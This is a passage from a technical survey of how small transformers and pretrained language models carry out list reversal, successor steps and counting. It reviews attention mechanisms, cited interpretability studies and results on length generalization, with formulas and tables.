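Reversal also depends on the order of the input, and a model can again find the next letter by position or by content. In copying, the letter to read moves forward with the output and stays the same distance behind it, but in reversal the letter moves backward, so the distance grows with every step.

### The position-based rule

Suppose a list of $n$ letters occupies positions 1 to $n$, with SEP at position $n+1$. The model then predicts output $j$ at position $n+j$, starting at SEP, and the correct letter is at position $n+1-j$. The distance between the two positions is

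$$(n+j) - (n+1-j) = 2j-1$$

and their sum is

$$(n+j) + (n+1-j) = 2n+1$$

The distance therefore goes 1, 3, 5 and so on, while the sum stays the same throughout the list. For D B A C, the sum is 9:

| Output | Reading position | Letter to read | Its position | Distance back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (SEP) | C | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 (C) | A | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 (A) | B | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 (B) | D | 1 | 7 |

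An attention map has a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. In reversal, the strong weight moves one column to the left with each row down, forming an anti-diagonal, a line from upper right to lower left. In copying, it moves one column to the right, forming a line parallel to the main diagonal.

If all lists have the same length, one head with absolute positional encodings is enough to reverse them. The positional part of its attention score only has to be high for pairs of positions that add up to $2n+1$. This fails when lengths vary, because position 7 must read position 2 in a list of four but position 4 in a list of five. The token at position 7 is an ordinary letter in both cases, so a single layer cannot determine which length applies.

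However, the distance $2j-1$ does not depend on $n$, unlike the distance in copying. A model that tracked how many letters it had written could therefore look 1, 3 and 5 places back in a list of any length.

### The content-based alternative

A model could instead find the letter it has just written in the input, and write the letter that came before it there. The first layer stores each token's predecessor, as in copying, but the second layer swaps the roles of key and value. An induction head, as *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes it, matches the stored predecessor and outputs the original token. For reversal, the head has to match the original token and output the stored predecessor. In the notation of the last section:

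| Task | Score of position $j$ | What the head adds to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{j-1}$ | $W_{OV}^{(2)} x_j$ |
| Reversal | $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j$ | $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{j-1}$ |

The swap creates a problem that copying does not have, because every token matches itself. For D B A C, the head finds these predecessors:

| Current token | Predecessor at its copy in the input | Predecessor at the current position | Correct next letter |
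|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | none | C | C |
| C | A | SEP | A |
| A | B | C | B |
| B | D | A | D |

At SEP the self-match is useful, because the token before SEP is the last letter of the list. At later positions the self-match gives the wrong answer but has the same score as the correct match. The second layer must therefore favour input positions. It could do this if another first-layer head marked the output positions by attending to SEP, which input positions cannot attend to.

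Repeated letters are still ambiguous. The reverse of D A B A C is C A B A D. In the input, D precedes the first A and B precedes the second. After writing either A, the model should write B the first time and D the second, but a head that matches only the current letter gives the two input As equal weight both times.

Matching two letters resolves this. After writing C A, the model looks for a C in the input with an A before it, and writes the letter two places before that C, which is B. After C A B A, it looks for a B with an A before it, and writes the letter two places before that B, which is D. The first layer now has to store two predecessors instead of one. The model still has to ignore its own output, because A B A is the same in both directions, so the output also contains a B with an A before it, and the letter two places before that B is C instead of D.

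Content-based reversal is a possible mechanism. The studies of trained models below do not show one that uses it.

### Models that reverse a list in place

The clearest attention maps come from models that write the whole reversed list at the input positions, as Qi and Zhong's bidirectional sorting model does with a sorted list. These models cannot use the content-based method because they have no previous output to look up.

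Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their program for reversal needs two layers with one head each:

1. Every position attends equally to the whole list and averages a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The average is $1/n$.
2. The MLP takes the reciprocal to get $n$ and subtracts the current position. Counting from zero, position $i$ gets the number $n-i-1$.
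3. The second layer attends to the position with that number and copies its token.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) works through the list a b c d e. In this example, the average is 0.2, the length is 5, and the positions to read are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Weiss and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on lists of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The best two-layer model got 99.99% of tokens right. One-layer models averaged 23.1%, and adding a second head and doubling the vector length raised the average only to 41.2%. The position arithmetic predicts this gap, because the third position must read the eighth token in a list of ten but the 48th in a list of fifty, and a single layer cannot pass the length to the query.

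In the trained two-layer model, the second head's attention map matches the anti-diagonal in the program. The first head attends more to the last position instead of equally to the whole list. Weiss and colleagues conclude that it has learned another way to find the length. It could plausibly read the number of the last position, which gives the length without averaging. The comparison is visual and uses one example list, and they did not force attention to test it.

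In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained models with the restricted design that lets researchers extract Python code. Their best program for lists of up to eight letters got 99.79% of tokens right, but it had three layers with eight heads each. The code was 1,893 lines long, or 713 after they removed redundant parts, so training had reached high accuracy without finding the short solution.

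They also wrote a short solution by hand. The first head reads the position of the end-of-sequence token, the MLP subtracts the current position, and the second head reads from the resulting position. To find out why training had not found this solution, they took a two-layer model for lists of up to 16 letters, set some of its components to match it, and trained the rest. Each attention head has two components, the choice of which variables it reads (such as tokens or positions) and a rule for matching queries with keys.

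| Components set in advance | Token accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| Both heads and the MLP's inputs | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| The same, without the MLP's inputs | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| The same, without the first head's matching rule | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| The same, without the first head's variables | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| The same, without the second head's matching rule | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
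| The same, without the second head's variables | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

In rows three to seven, only the named component starts from random values. One run without the first head's matching rule still reached 99.1%, so Friedman and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that one random attention component is enough to make the model fail. The second head, which has to learn the anti-diagonal, seems to be the hardest part.

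Attention is also the slowest part to learn in ordinary transformers on a related task. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained one-layer, one-head models with absolute positions to read 16 numbers and a SEP token, then write the sum of each neighbouring pair. The loss stayed level and then dropped suddenly, but the share of attention on the correct positions began to rise before the drop. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When Gopalani and Hu fixed the attention weights at their final values and retrained the other parts, the plateau disappeared. Fixing the MLP or the embeddings instead did not help. Reversal may be harder to learn than this task, in which the positions to read are at constant distances, as in copying.

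### Reversing a list with labels

One layer with one head can reverse lists of many lengths if every item has a label showing its place in the order. Li and McClelland (2022) replaced positional encodings with such labels in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*. For each list, they drew random whole numbers up to 50 and assigned them to the items in ascending order, so a list of four might have the labels 7, 12, 31 and 40. The items were coloured, textured shapes of 125 kinds, and a causal model had to write each item with its label.

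The models were trained on lists of 5 to 25 items and tested on lists of 26 to 50. The table gives averages over four seeds, measured with the correct earlier outputs already in the sequence. Item accuracy is the share of correct features, so an item with the right shape and colour but the wrong texture counts as two thirds.

| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Item accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
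| Copying | 1 | 1 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Grouping by shape | 2 | 1 | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Sorting | 1 | 1 | 76.5% | 51.8% |
| Sorting | 1 | 2 | 91.0% | 78.0% |
| Sorting | 2 | 1 | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The labels make reversal similar to sorting distinct numbers. After writing the item labelled 31, the model must find the largest label below 31, which is 12. Copying uses the next-larger lookup, and reversal uses the same lookup in the opposite direction. Repeated items cause no ambiguity, because their labels differ. This would explain why one head is enough, but Li and McClelland analysed attention in their single-task models for sorting and grouping, not reversal.

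Sorting is harder here than in the integer models because the order depends on shape first, then colour, then texture. In the two-layer sorting models, the first layer attends mostly to unsorted items with the same shape as the current one, and the second attends to the item that comes next.

The labels also help with longer lists. Every label up to 50 occurs in training, and so do small gaps between labels. On average, half of the gaps in a list of 25 are 1, and every gap in a list of 50 is 1. The one-head sorters that failed on long lists were trained on far fewer small gaps.

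Reversal became less reliable when a single model learned six tasks. With two layers of one head each, label accuracy on reversal was 94.6% but item accuracy was only 64.3%, so the model often identified the next position correctly but failed to retrieve the item there. Item accuracy varied widely between seeds. It rose to 97.0% with two heads per layer.

### Positional and symbolic heads

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) separates the two kinds of lookup more cleanly than earlier work, with one task for each. In the index task, the last token gives a position and the model must output the symbol at that position. In the retrieval task, the model must find a symbol that occurs only once earlier in the sequence. A one-layer, attention-only transformer can solve the index task with a purely positional head and the retrieval task with a purely symbolic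 head, which attends to particular symbols wherever they appear.

Reversal by position is a series of index tasks with the indices $n, n-1, \ldots, 1$. Reversal by content starts each step with a retrieval task, and repeated letters violate that task's condition that the symbol occurs only once.

The models in this study use RoPE. If the angle between neighbouring positions is larger than $2\pi/n$, the rotation comes full circle before the end of the list, and more than one position can receive the highest attention. With an angle of 36 degrees, for example, positions 3 and 13 are indistinguishable. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) followed attention heads through training and found that accuracy on both kinds of task was highest when the heads were purely positional or purely symbolic. The models that Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen trained to copy words mixed the two methods,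 so pure heads may be more typical of tasks that need only one kind of information.

### Lists of unusual length

A head that has learned absolute positions fails on new lengths in a predictable way. Suppose it has trained only on lists of four, where position 5 reads position 4, position 6 reads 3, position 7 reads 2 and position 8 reads 1. If we give it D B A C E, SEP moves to position 6:

| Reading position | Position the head reads | Output | Correct output |
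|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (SEP) | 3 | A | E |
| 7 | 2 | B | C |
| 8 | 1 | D | A |
| 9 | not trained | unpredictable | B |
| 10 | not trained | unpredictable | D |

The model can also fail on a shorter list. For the list D B A, SEP is at position 4, where the model was never trained to predict an output. At position 5, the head reads position 4 and so returns SEP.

Training on several lengths does not remove the problem. If the training lists have up to eight letters, the sequences have up to 17 positions, but a list of ten letters needs 21. If the model learns a separate vector for each position, the vectors for positions 18 to 21 still have their random initial values. Positions 9 and 10 hold input letters, although in training they held only SEP or outputs. The two positions that the head has to connect at each step add up to 21, while the highest sum in training was 17. The model was therefore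 not trained on any of the ten steps, even those where both positions appeared in training.

A model that used the distance $2j-1$ should fail only on the last two outputs in a list of ten, because the first eight need distances of 1 to 15, all of which occurred in training. A model that used absolute positions should fail from the first letter, so measuring accuracy separately for each output would distinguish the two methods. The results of Weiss and colleagues cannot distinguish them, because their test lists had the same range of lengths as their training lists.

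### Detecting palindromes

A palindrome is a list that equals its own reverse, so a model that detects palindromes has to compare the same pairs of positions as one that reverses lists. In a list of $n$ letters without a separator, the letter at position $i$ has to match the letter at position $n+1-i$. With causal attention, only positions in the second half can attend to their partners, which is enough because each pair needs only one comparison.

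For a fixed length, a simple construction has three steps. A first-layer head copies the partner's letter to each position in the second half, an MLP compares it with the letter already there, and a second-layer head at the end checks for mismatches. The first head's attention map is again an anti-diagonal. If the final head averages over all $n/2$ comparisons, a single mismatch changes the average by only $2/n$, which is small for long lists, so the head should attend mainly to mismatches.

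### A proof that causal models cannot invert a permutation in place

In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) gave a model a description of a permutation, which is a rule for rearranging a list, followed by a list rearranged by that rule. The model must restore the original order. They prove that a causal, attention-only transformer of any depth cannot do this for any permutation that moves at least one element. Reversal is such a permutation, so the result seems to rule it out altogether.

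The proof depends on the model having to output the restored list in order at the positions of the input, one element per position. Suppose the original list was D B A C and the model receives it as C A B D. The D must come first in the answer, with three more letters after it, so the model has to output it at or before the position of the C. But the D is three positions later in the input, and causal attention prevents any position from receiving information about later ones. More layers don't help, because the same restriction applies in each.

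Alur and colleagues use a simplified transformer that has no MLPs and in which each layer's output is concatenated with its input rather than added to it. These simplifications probably matter little for the negative result, since an MLP could not move the D forward either.

Two changes make the task possible with only two attention layers. One is to remove the causal restriction. In an experiment with lists of ten elements, the error of a trained causal model stayed at about 2.5, the level of random guessing, while the same model with bidirectional attention reached about 0.00015. Weiss and colleagues' models also have bidirectional attention, which is why they can reverse a list in place.

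The other change is to add blank tokens after the input, one for each element of the answer, so that the model can write the restored list at positions that come after the whole input. Reversal after a separator has the same advantage, because the model predicts the first letter of the reversed list at SEP and the others at later positions. Every letter it needs is therefore at an earlier position.

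## Stepping to the next item in a fixed order

The successor step can output a token that isn't in the input, whereas sorting, copying and reversing only output tokens from the input. In the list 5 9 12, the successor step goes from 5 to 6 without using the rest of the list. The next-larger lookup goes from 5 to 9, which requires searching the list but no arithmetic.

### A table one step off the diagonal

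A copying head has large entries on the diagonal of its OV table. If we move those entries down by one row, the head increments instead. With a vocabulary of four numbers and invented values, the table is:

| Output token | Attending to 1 | Attending to 2 | Attending to 3 | Attending to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

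The QK circuit only has to find the item to increment. In a sentence such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", that item appears earlier in the text, so an attention head must fetch it. If the item is the current token, the model doesn't need attention, because the direct path can contain the same off-diagonal table.

### Separate entries or a shared shift

Suppose the vocabulary is 1, 2, 3, one, two, three. A model could learn four unrelated entries: 1 to 2, 2 to 3, one to two, and two to three. It could also represent each token as the sum of a vector $u_i$ for its place in the order (its index) and a vector $f$ for its family, here digits or words. The OV circuit then needs a single rule, which replaces $u_i$ with $u_{i+1}$ and leaves $f$ alone. The logit of a token with index $j$ and family $g$ is

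$$u_j \cdot u_{i+1} + g \cdot f$$

If these vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, attending to "two" gives the following logits. For comparison, the first row shows a table with separate entries of size 2.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | one | two | three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared shift | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both versions predict "three". The shared shift also gives some support to 3, which has the right index but belongs to the wrong family, and to the other number words. Its advantage is that adding "first", "second" and "third" to the vocabulary requires only one new family vector and no new steps.

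An off-diagonal line in the OV table fits either version. A researcher can tell them apart by changing only the index part of a token's vector. If the families share one shift, the same change should work in every family.

### A head that turns Monday into Tuesday

Most of the evidence on successors comes from pretrained language models, which learned to increment as a by-product of predicting text. In *mechanistically interpreting time in gpt 2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", one for each day. They then passed each head's output directly through the unembedding to see which tokens scored highest. Only head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9, counting from zero) ranked the correct day above the other six on all seven prompts. In a seven-by-seven table of this head's effect on the days, the strongest entries lie one step off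 the diagonal.

The head puts about 21% of its attention on the day and most of the rest on the start of the text. When Gould and colleagues forced all of its attention onto the day, the model's predictions improved. The word "tomorrow" seems to control how strongly the head attends to the day. Adding five times that word's unembedding vector before layer 9 raised the attention on the day to 59%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to 3%.

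Other heads copy the current day, which competes with the answer. Gould and colleagues built a reduced version of the model from the first layer's MLP, head 9.1 and one copying head, 10.3, and forced both heads to attend to the day. This version failed on two of the seven prompts. For Monday it predicted "Tuesday" without the leading space, and for Sunday the copying was too strong. When they added back the layer 9 MLP, which lowers the current day's logit, the reduced model got all seven right. These few parts can therefore do the task, though seven prompts are a small test.

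### Successor heads across models

Gould and a partly different group extended this work in *Successor Heads* (2023), the fullest mechanistic study of the operation. It gives a score to every head in a model. For tokens from known sequences, such as numbers, days, months and letters, the successor score is the share for which the head's table ranks the next item first. The table is an "effective" OV circuit, in which each embedding passes through the first layer's MLP before it reaches the head:

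$$W_U\, W_O W_V\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The extra step makes sense because a head in a later layer never reads the raw embedding. High-scoring heads appeared in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, and in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

To find out how incrementing works, the researchers decomposed the heads' input vectors into features. Some features respond to the same index in different families, as the shared shift requires. The most important ones depend on the index's remainder after division by 10 (the index modulo 10), so 5, 15 and 25 share a feature.

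They then edited the vectors. If the head uses these features, subtracting the feature for remainder 5 from the vector for 25 and adding the one for remainder 7 should make it output 28 instead of 26. Edits of this kind succeeded in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. A random choice among twelve months would be right about 8% of the time, so the months share something with the numbers, but the features don't describe the months completely.

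The same edits failed for days and letters, even though the heads can increment both. For these families the model must use other information, perhaps something closer to a separate entry for each item. The heads also have a general bias towards numbers greater than the attended one, which works against edits that lower the index. If we change 28 into 22, the answer should be 23, but the bias still favours numbers above 28.

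In ordinary text, a successor head in Pythia increments items and also contributes to other predictions, such as completing acronyms.

### Later findings that complicate the picture

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) confirms that head 9.1 has the highest successor score in GPT-2 Small. For number words the score is 90.63%, against an average of 2.97% across all heads. But given a month, this head, unlike any other, outputs the next rank instead of the next month, so February would lead to "third".

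Gould and colleagues had reported that their findings on days extend to months. The two results may be compatible, because they compared the twelve months only with each other. The next month could score highest among the months and still score lower than a rank. A shared shift would also produce an index that increments correctly but comes out in the wrong family, if the family part were weak.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether other models rely on such heads. Xu gave five consecutive items to three models with about a billion active parameters and asked for the sixth. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively to the latest item, which is the attention pattern of a successor head. Xu then replaced their outputs with averages and compared the damage with that from doing the same to random heads in the same layers.

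| Model | Accuracy | Change without the five heads | Change without five random heads (mean and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 points | −21.0 ± 29.5 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 points | −57.5 ± 18.1 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −1.7 points | −21.3 ± 31.7 points |

The drop in OLMo is not decisive, because all five heads are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does severe damage. In OLMoE, removing the chosen heads hardly affects accuracy, while removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowers it by 57.6 points. Even in Pythia, the top candidate head gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the latest item.

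These results count against the idea that every model continues sequences with the same kind of head. They don't show that successor heads are missing from these models, because Xu chose heads by where they attend, not by what their OV tables do. Five items in a row also provide more context than a single "Monday", and previous-token heads could help identify the text as a sequence. The test also consists mostly of number sequences. Its 118 sequences match the total for every possible run of days, months, ordinals up to ten and numbers up to 99, which would make 94 of them runs of numbers.

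### The ends of the order

In the four-number table, 4 has no successor, so its column is all zeros and the rest of the model determines the output. If the order wraps around, as the days of the week do, the table needs one more large entry, in the top right corner. With separate entries, this requires nothing extra.

A shared shift is harder because the step has to depend on the family as well as the index. After index 7, days must go back to 1 and months must go on to 8. Remainders modulo 10 don't help, because February (index 2) and December (index 12) have the same remainder. This could partly explain why the edits failed for days, but they also failed for letters, which don't wrap around.

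A model can build the wrap into the representation by placing the items on a circle. With $n$ items, item $i$ (counting from zero) is at an angle of $2\pi i/n$, and the OV circuit rotates the vector by one further step. The logit of candidate $c$ is then proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(i+1-c)}{n}\right)$$

With the seven days spaced evenly around a circle, each step is about 51 degrees. The correct day gets a value of 1, its two neighbours 0.62, and the others −0.22 or −0.90. No special rule is needed for Sunday, because one more step around the circle leads to Monday.

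Small transformers can learn this kind of representation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with $P$ hours. The model represents $a+b$ as a rotation. It then rotates back by each possible answer $c$, and the answer that matches best gets the highest logit. Stepping to the next item is the special case $b=1$. This result doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the same method for days of the week.

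### When the next item takes several tokens

A table that maps each token to the next one also fails when a number spans several tokens. Going from 29 to 30 changes both digits, and whether the first digit changes depends on the second. *Understanding the Countably Infinite* (2023), which uses small networks without attention to model how children learn to count, treats these place-value boundaries as critical to naming the next number.

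In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to find the successor of a binary number, where adding one often changes several digits. The textbook method starts at the last digit and moves left. It turns each 1 into a 0 until it reaches a 0, turns that into a 1, and leaves the rest alone. For example, 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve).

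A model that writes from left to right must identify where the changes begin before it reaches them. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the model's procedure by altering tokens and positional encodings while it was writing. The model calculates how long the answer will be and where the unchanged part ends. It copies that part, writes a single 1, and then writes 0s until it reaches the planned length. For 1011, it copies the first 1, writes a 1, and then writes two 0s, producing 1100.

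This procedure depends more on positions than on digits. The model could still complete a partly written answer correctly after the researchers corrupted some of the digits already written. Their reconstruction of the procedure predicted up to 91% of the model's failures, which strongly supports it. The reconstruction doesn't describe every model, since different learning rates seemed to produce different procedures.

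### Counting up

Counting combines the successor with a decision about when to stop. In a task from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, a model receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must write every integer from $a$ to $b$, followed by an end token:

| Sequence so far | Current token | Number above it in the sequence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 16 SEP | SEP | – | 12 |
| 12 16 SEP 12 | 12 | 16 | 13 |
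| 12 16 SEP 12 13 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| 12 16 SEP 12 13 14 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 12 16 SEP 12 13 14 15 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 16 SEP 12 13 14 15 16 | 16 | none | end |

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted the procedure from a small transformer trained on this task. They rewrote the model as a program whose variables stand for tokens and positions, then removed every part they could without changing its predictions much. They accepted a program if it agreed with the model at every output position on at least 90% of inputs, so it may differ from the model on the rest.

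In the counting program, an off-diagonal table on the direct path does the increment, mapping 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on without attention. Attention handles the start and the end. The model writes the end token when it finds no larger number.

The stopping test has to be separate because the table's only input is the current token. After 14, the model must write 15 if $b$ is 16 but stop if $b$ is 14, and the column for 14 is the same in both cases. In another of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the strings run from a to e in order, with each letter repeated any number of times. The current letter alone determines what may follow, so the direct table is the entire program.

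Checking for a larger number is also a better test than checking whether the current token equals $b$. A head that detects a second copy of the current token would respond after 16, but also after the first 12, because both numbers are in the prompt. A larger number is present until the count reaches $b$ and absent from then on. If the model misses the end and writes 17, the test still indicates that it should stop.

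In an invented example, the direct path adds 10 to the logit of the next integer, and the end token has a constant logit of 15. One head attends to a larger number if the list has one, and to SEP otherwise. Attending fully to a number lowers the end token's logit by 10, while attending to SEP leaves it unchanged. At 14, the list still has a larger number, so the end token's logit drops to 5 and the next integer's logit of 10 is higher. At 16, no larger number remains, so the end token keeps its logit of 15, which exceeds the next integer's 10.

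The model stops only if SEP gets more than half of this head's attention at the last number. By then the head's attention is split among SEP, $a$, $b$ and everything the model has written. If the $n$ numbers in the sequence all have the same score, SEP's score must exceed theirs by more than $\log n$. This lead is about 1.9 for the count from 12 to 16, and 4.6 for a count of a hundred numbers. With a smaller lead, the model would count past $b$, although each increment would still be correct.

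## When the learned procedures extend to longer lists

A model shows length generalization if it is correct on lists longer than any in its training data. Let $K$ be the length of the longest training list and $A(n)$ the model's accuracy on lists of length $n$. The model generalizes to length $M$ if $A(n)$ stays above a chosen threshold for every $n$ from $K+1$ to $M$. The result depends on the threshold, how far $M$ is beyond $K$, how the tester samples the lists, and whether $A(n)$ is the fraction of correct tokens or of entirely correct lists.

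Sequence accuracy falls with length even if each step stays equally reliable. If a model gets 0.1% of tokens wrong, with independent errors, it gets 98.4% of lists of 16 tokens entirely right but only 77% of lists of 256. A larger drop means the steps have become less reliable.

### Three causes and how to test for them

A longer list occupies positions, or spans distances, that never occurred in training. It also gives the softmax more tokens to divide attention among, which lowers the share of the right one. And a random long list has different contents from a random short one, such as smaller gaps or more repeated strings. These changes normally happen together, but a researcher can separate them:

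| Possible cause | Test | Result if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| New positions | Move a list of familiar length to later positions | Accuracy falls although the list is no longer |
| Attention spread over more tokens | Multiply all attention scores by a number above 1 on long lists | Accuracy recovers |
| A different mix of inputs | Build lists of familiar length with the small gaps or repeats of long ones | Accuracy falls although the list is no longer |

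The first test has to change for models that encode distances between tokens instead of absolute positions. Moving the whole sequence leaves those distances the same, so the tester has to increase the distance between input and output by inserting tokens the model has learned to ignore.

The second test can give a false negative, because sharper attention makes the error worse if a wrong token already has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues' adaptive temperature, a test of this kind, raised accuracy on large sets only slightly, so spreading was probably not the main problem there.

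Gatmiry and colleagues applied the third test by giving single-stage sorters short runs of consecutive integers. A model can also fail for more than one reason. In 2020, Yan and colleagues found that their sorting transformer confused close numbers and that its attention blurred after the eighth output.

### Predicting success from short programs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which tasks a transformer will extend to longer inputs. They wrote programs in RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP language that Weiss and colleagues used for reversal. A RASP-L program turns a sequence into another of the same length. Each line either changes every element separately or imitates an attention head. To imitate a head, every position selects earlier positions by a comparison, such as "larger than the current token", and takes the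 average, minimum or maximum of their values. A program can't use loops or branches. It may compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic with them.

That last rule excludes Weiss and colleagues' reversal program, which calculates the position $n-i-1$. It also excludes copying by looking back a distance equal to the length of the list. Zhou and colleagues argue that the positional encodings a model learns for such arithmetic at length 20 are unlikely to work at length 50.

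The RASP-L conjecture of Zhou and colleagues is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length and the solution has a short RASP-L program. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. The conjecture concerns the model's behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that its weights will resemble a compiled version of the program.

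For sorting, the program has one line, which finds the smallest token in the sequence that is larger than the current one. This is the next-larger lookup. The tests on list tasks came out as the conjecture predicts:

| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up | Yes | Nearly perfect up to length 150 after training on lengths up to 60 or more |
| Finding the most frequent element | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training on lengths up to 10 |
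| Sorting distinct numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training on lengths up to 35 or more |
| Copying distinct tokens | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training on lengths up to 40 |
| Copying lists of two repeated tokens | No | Fails |

The models learned a vector for each position. To give every vector some training, Zhou and colleagues packed several examples into one long sequence and shifted it by a random amount. This largely rules out untrained positions as a cause of failure. Most results are medians over 20 seeds, and a list counts as correct only if the whole output is right.

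The sorting result covers a fairly small change in the gaps between neighboring numbers in the sorted list. The lists contain distinct numbers from 100 possible values, so the share of gaps equal to 1 rises from 35% at length 35 to 50% at length 50. That share rose from 6% to 100% when Gatmiry and colleagues went from lists of 16 to lists of 256.

For counting, they also tested the parts of the procedure separately by giving the models a start and an end number followed by random numbers in place of a correct count. The models nearly always added one to the latest number, even in sequences longer than those in training. Stopping at the right point generalized less well, since most mistakes involved the end token, which some models wrote too early or failed to write after the last number.

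Writing out intermediate steps can make a task harder. When the model had to do this before naming the most frequent element, it learned more slowly and did worse on longer lists. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the steps needing a longer RASP-L program than the answer.

### A formal version of the conjecture

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced RASP-L with a precisely defined class of procedures and proved a theorem about an idealized learner.

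For each $n$, this learner considers the transformers with room for $n$ tokens that give the right output on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens, and picks one that is close to the simplest. Simpler transformers have fewer layers and heads, smaller weights, lower numerical precision and less attention that depends on position alone. According to the theorem, if some procedure in the class solves the task at all lengths, then for all large enough $n$ the chosen transformer is right on every input of up to $n$ tokens, twice the length it had to fit.

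Procedures in the class can use position either by following a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, or by referring to tokens a fixed short distance away, such as the previous one. C-RASP, a small language for writing such procedures, works mainly by counting. A program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add or subtract counts, and compare them.

This is enough to sort lists with repeated values using the method from Awasthi and Gupta's construction. The program compares how many copies of the current token appear before and after SEP to determine whether to write it again or move on to the next larger value.

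Huang, Yang and colleagues prove the two results for copying in the table below. We can derive the other results by writing a program or by adapting their argument.

| Task | Positional information the program needs | Guaranteed to generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the maximum or the most frequent element | None | Yes |
| Sorting, with or without repeats | None | Yes |
| Counting up | None | Yes |
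| Copying distinct tokens | The previous token | Yes |
| Reversing distinct tokens | The previous token | Yes |
| Copying or reversing any list | No program exists | No |

The negative result comes from counting bits. Heads in this class can select a distant token by what it is or by the tokens near it, but not by its exact position. Later positions therefore depend on the list only through a fixed number of totals. Each total is at most $N$ for a list of $N$ tokens, so together they take about $C \log N$ bits, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. A random list of $N$ tokens drawn from two letters contains $N$ bits of information. With $C = 20$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the totals hold about 200 bits, too few to reproduce the list forward or in reverse.

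If a task has no program, the learner's transformers must keep growing in layers, heads, weights or precision as $n$ increases. The theorem still allows them to generalize from $n/2$ to $n$.

The theory behind the guarantees for distinct tokens assumes a fixed vocabulary, so a list of distinct tokens can't be longer than the vocabulary. The guarantee for copying covers a more general task, in which the model predicts which tokens have followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Copying distinct tokens is a special case. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the guarantees for a later version called C\*-RASP also allow the vocabulary to grow.

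### The gap between the ideal learner and training

The theorem's assumptions remove all three causes of failure described at the start of this section. The learner must use position in a way that doesn't change when the input is shifted, which removes the problem of new positions. Unlike ordinary transformers, the model multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts the spreading of attention. The learner also fits every input of length up to $n/2$, and these inputs include every run of consecutive integers up to that length, however rare such runs are in random lists.

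The theory has nevertheless predicted the behaviour of ordinary models well. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens and the test inputs had 101 to 150. Models generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers found C-RASP programs, and failed on the four for which they proved that no such program exists. Models found copying easy when the tokens were distinct and hard when tokens repeated.

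These results are better evidence of what a suitable model can do than of what a typical one does. The researchers tried increasingly complex settings until one performed well on inputs of up to about 100 tokens, twice the training length. They would have rejected a setting that sorted lists of 50 perfectly but failed at 80.

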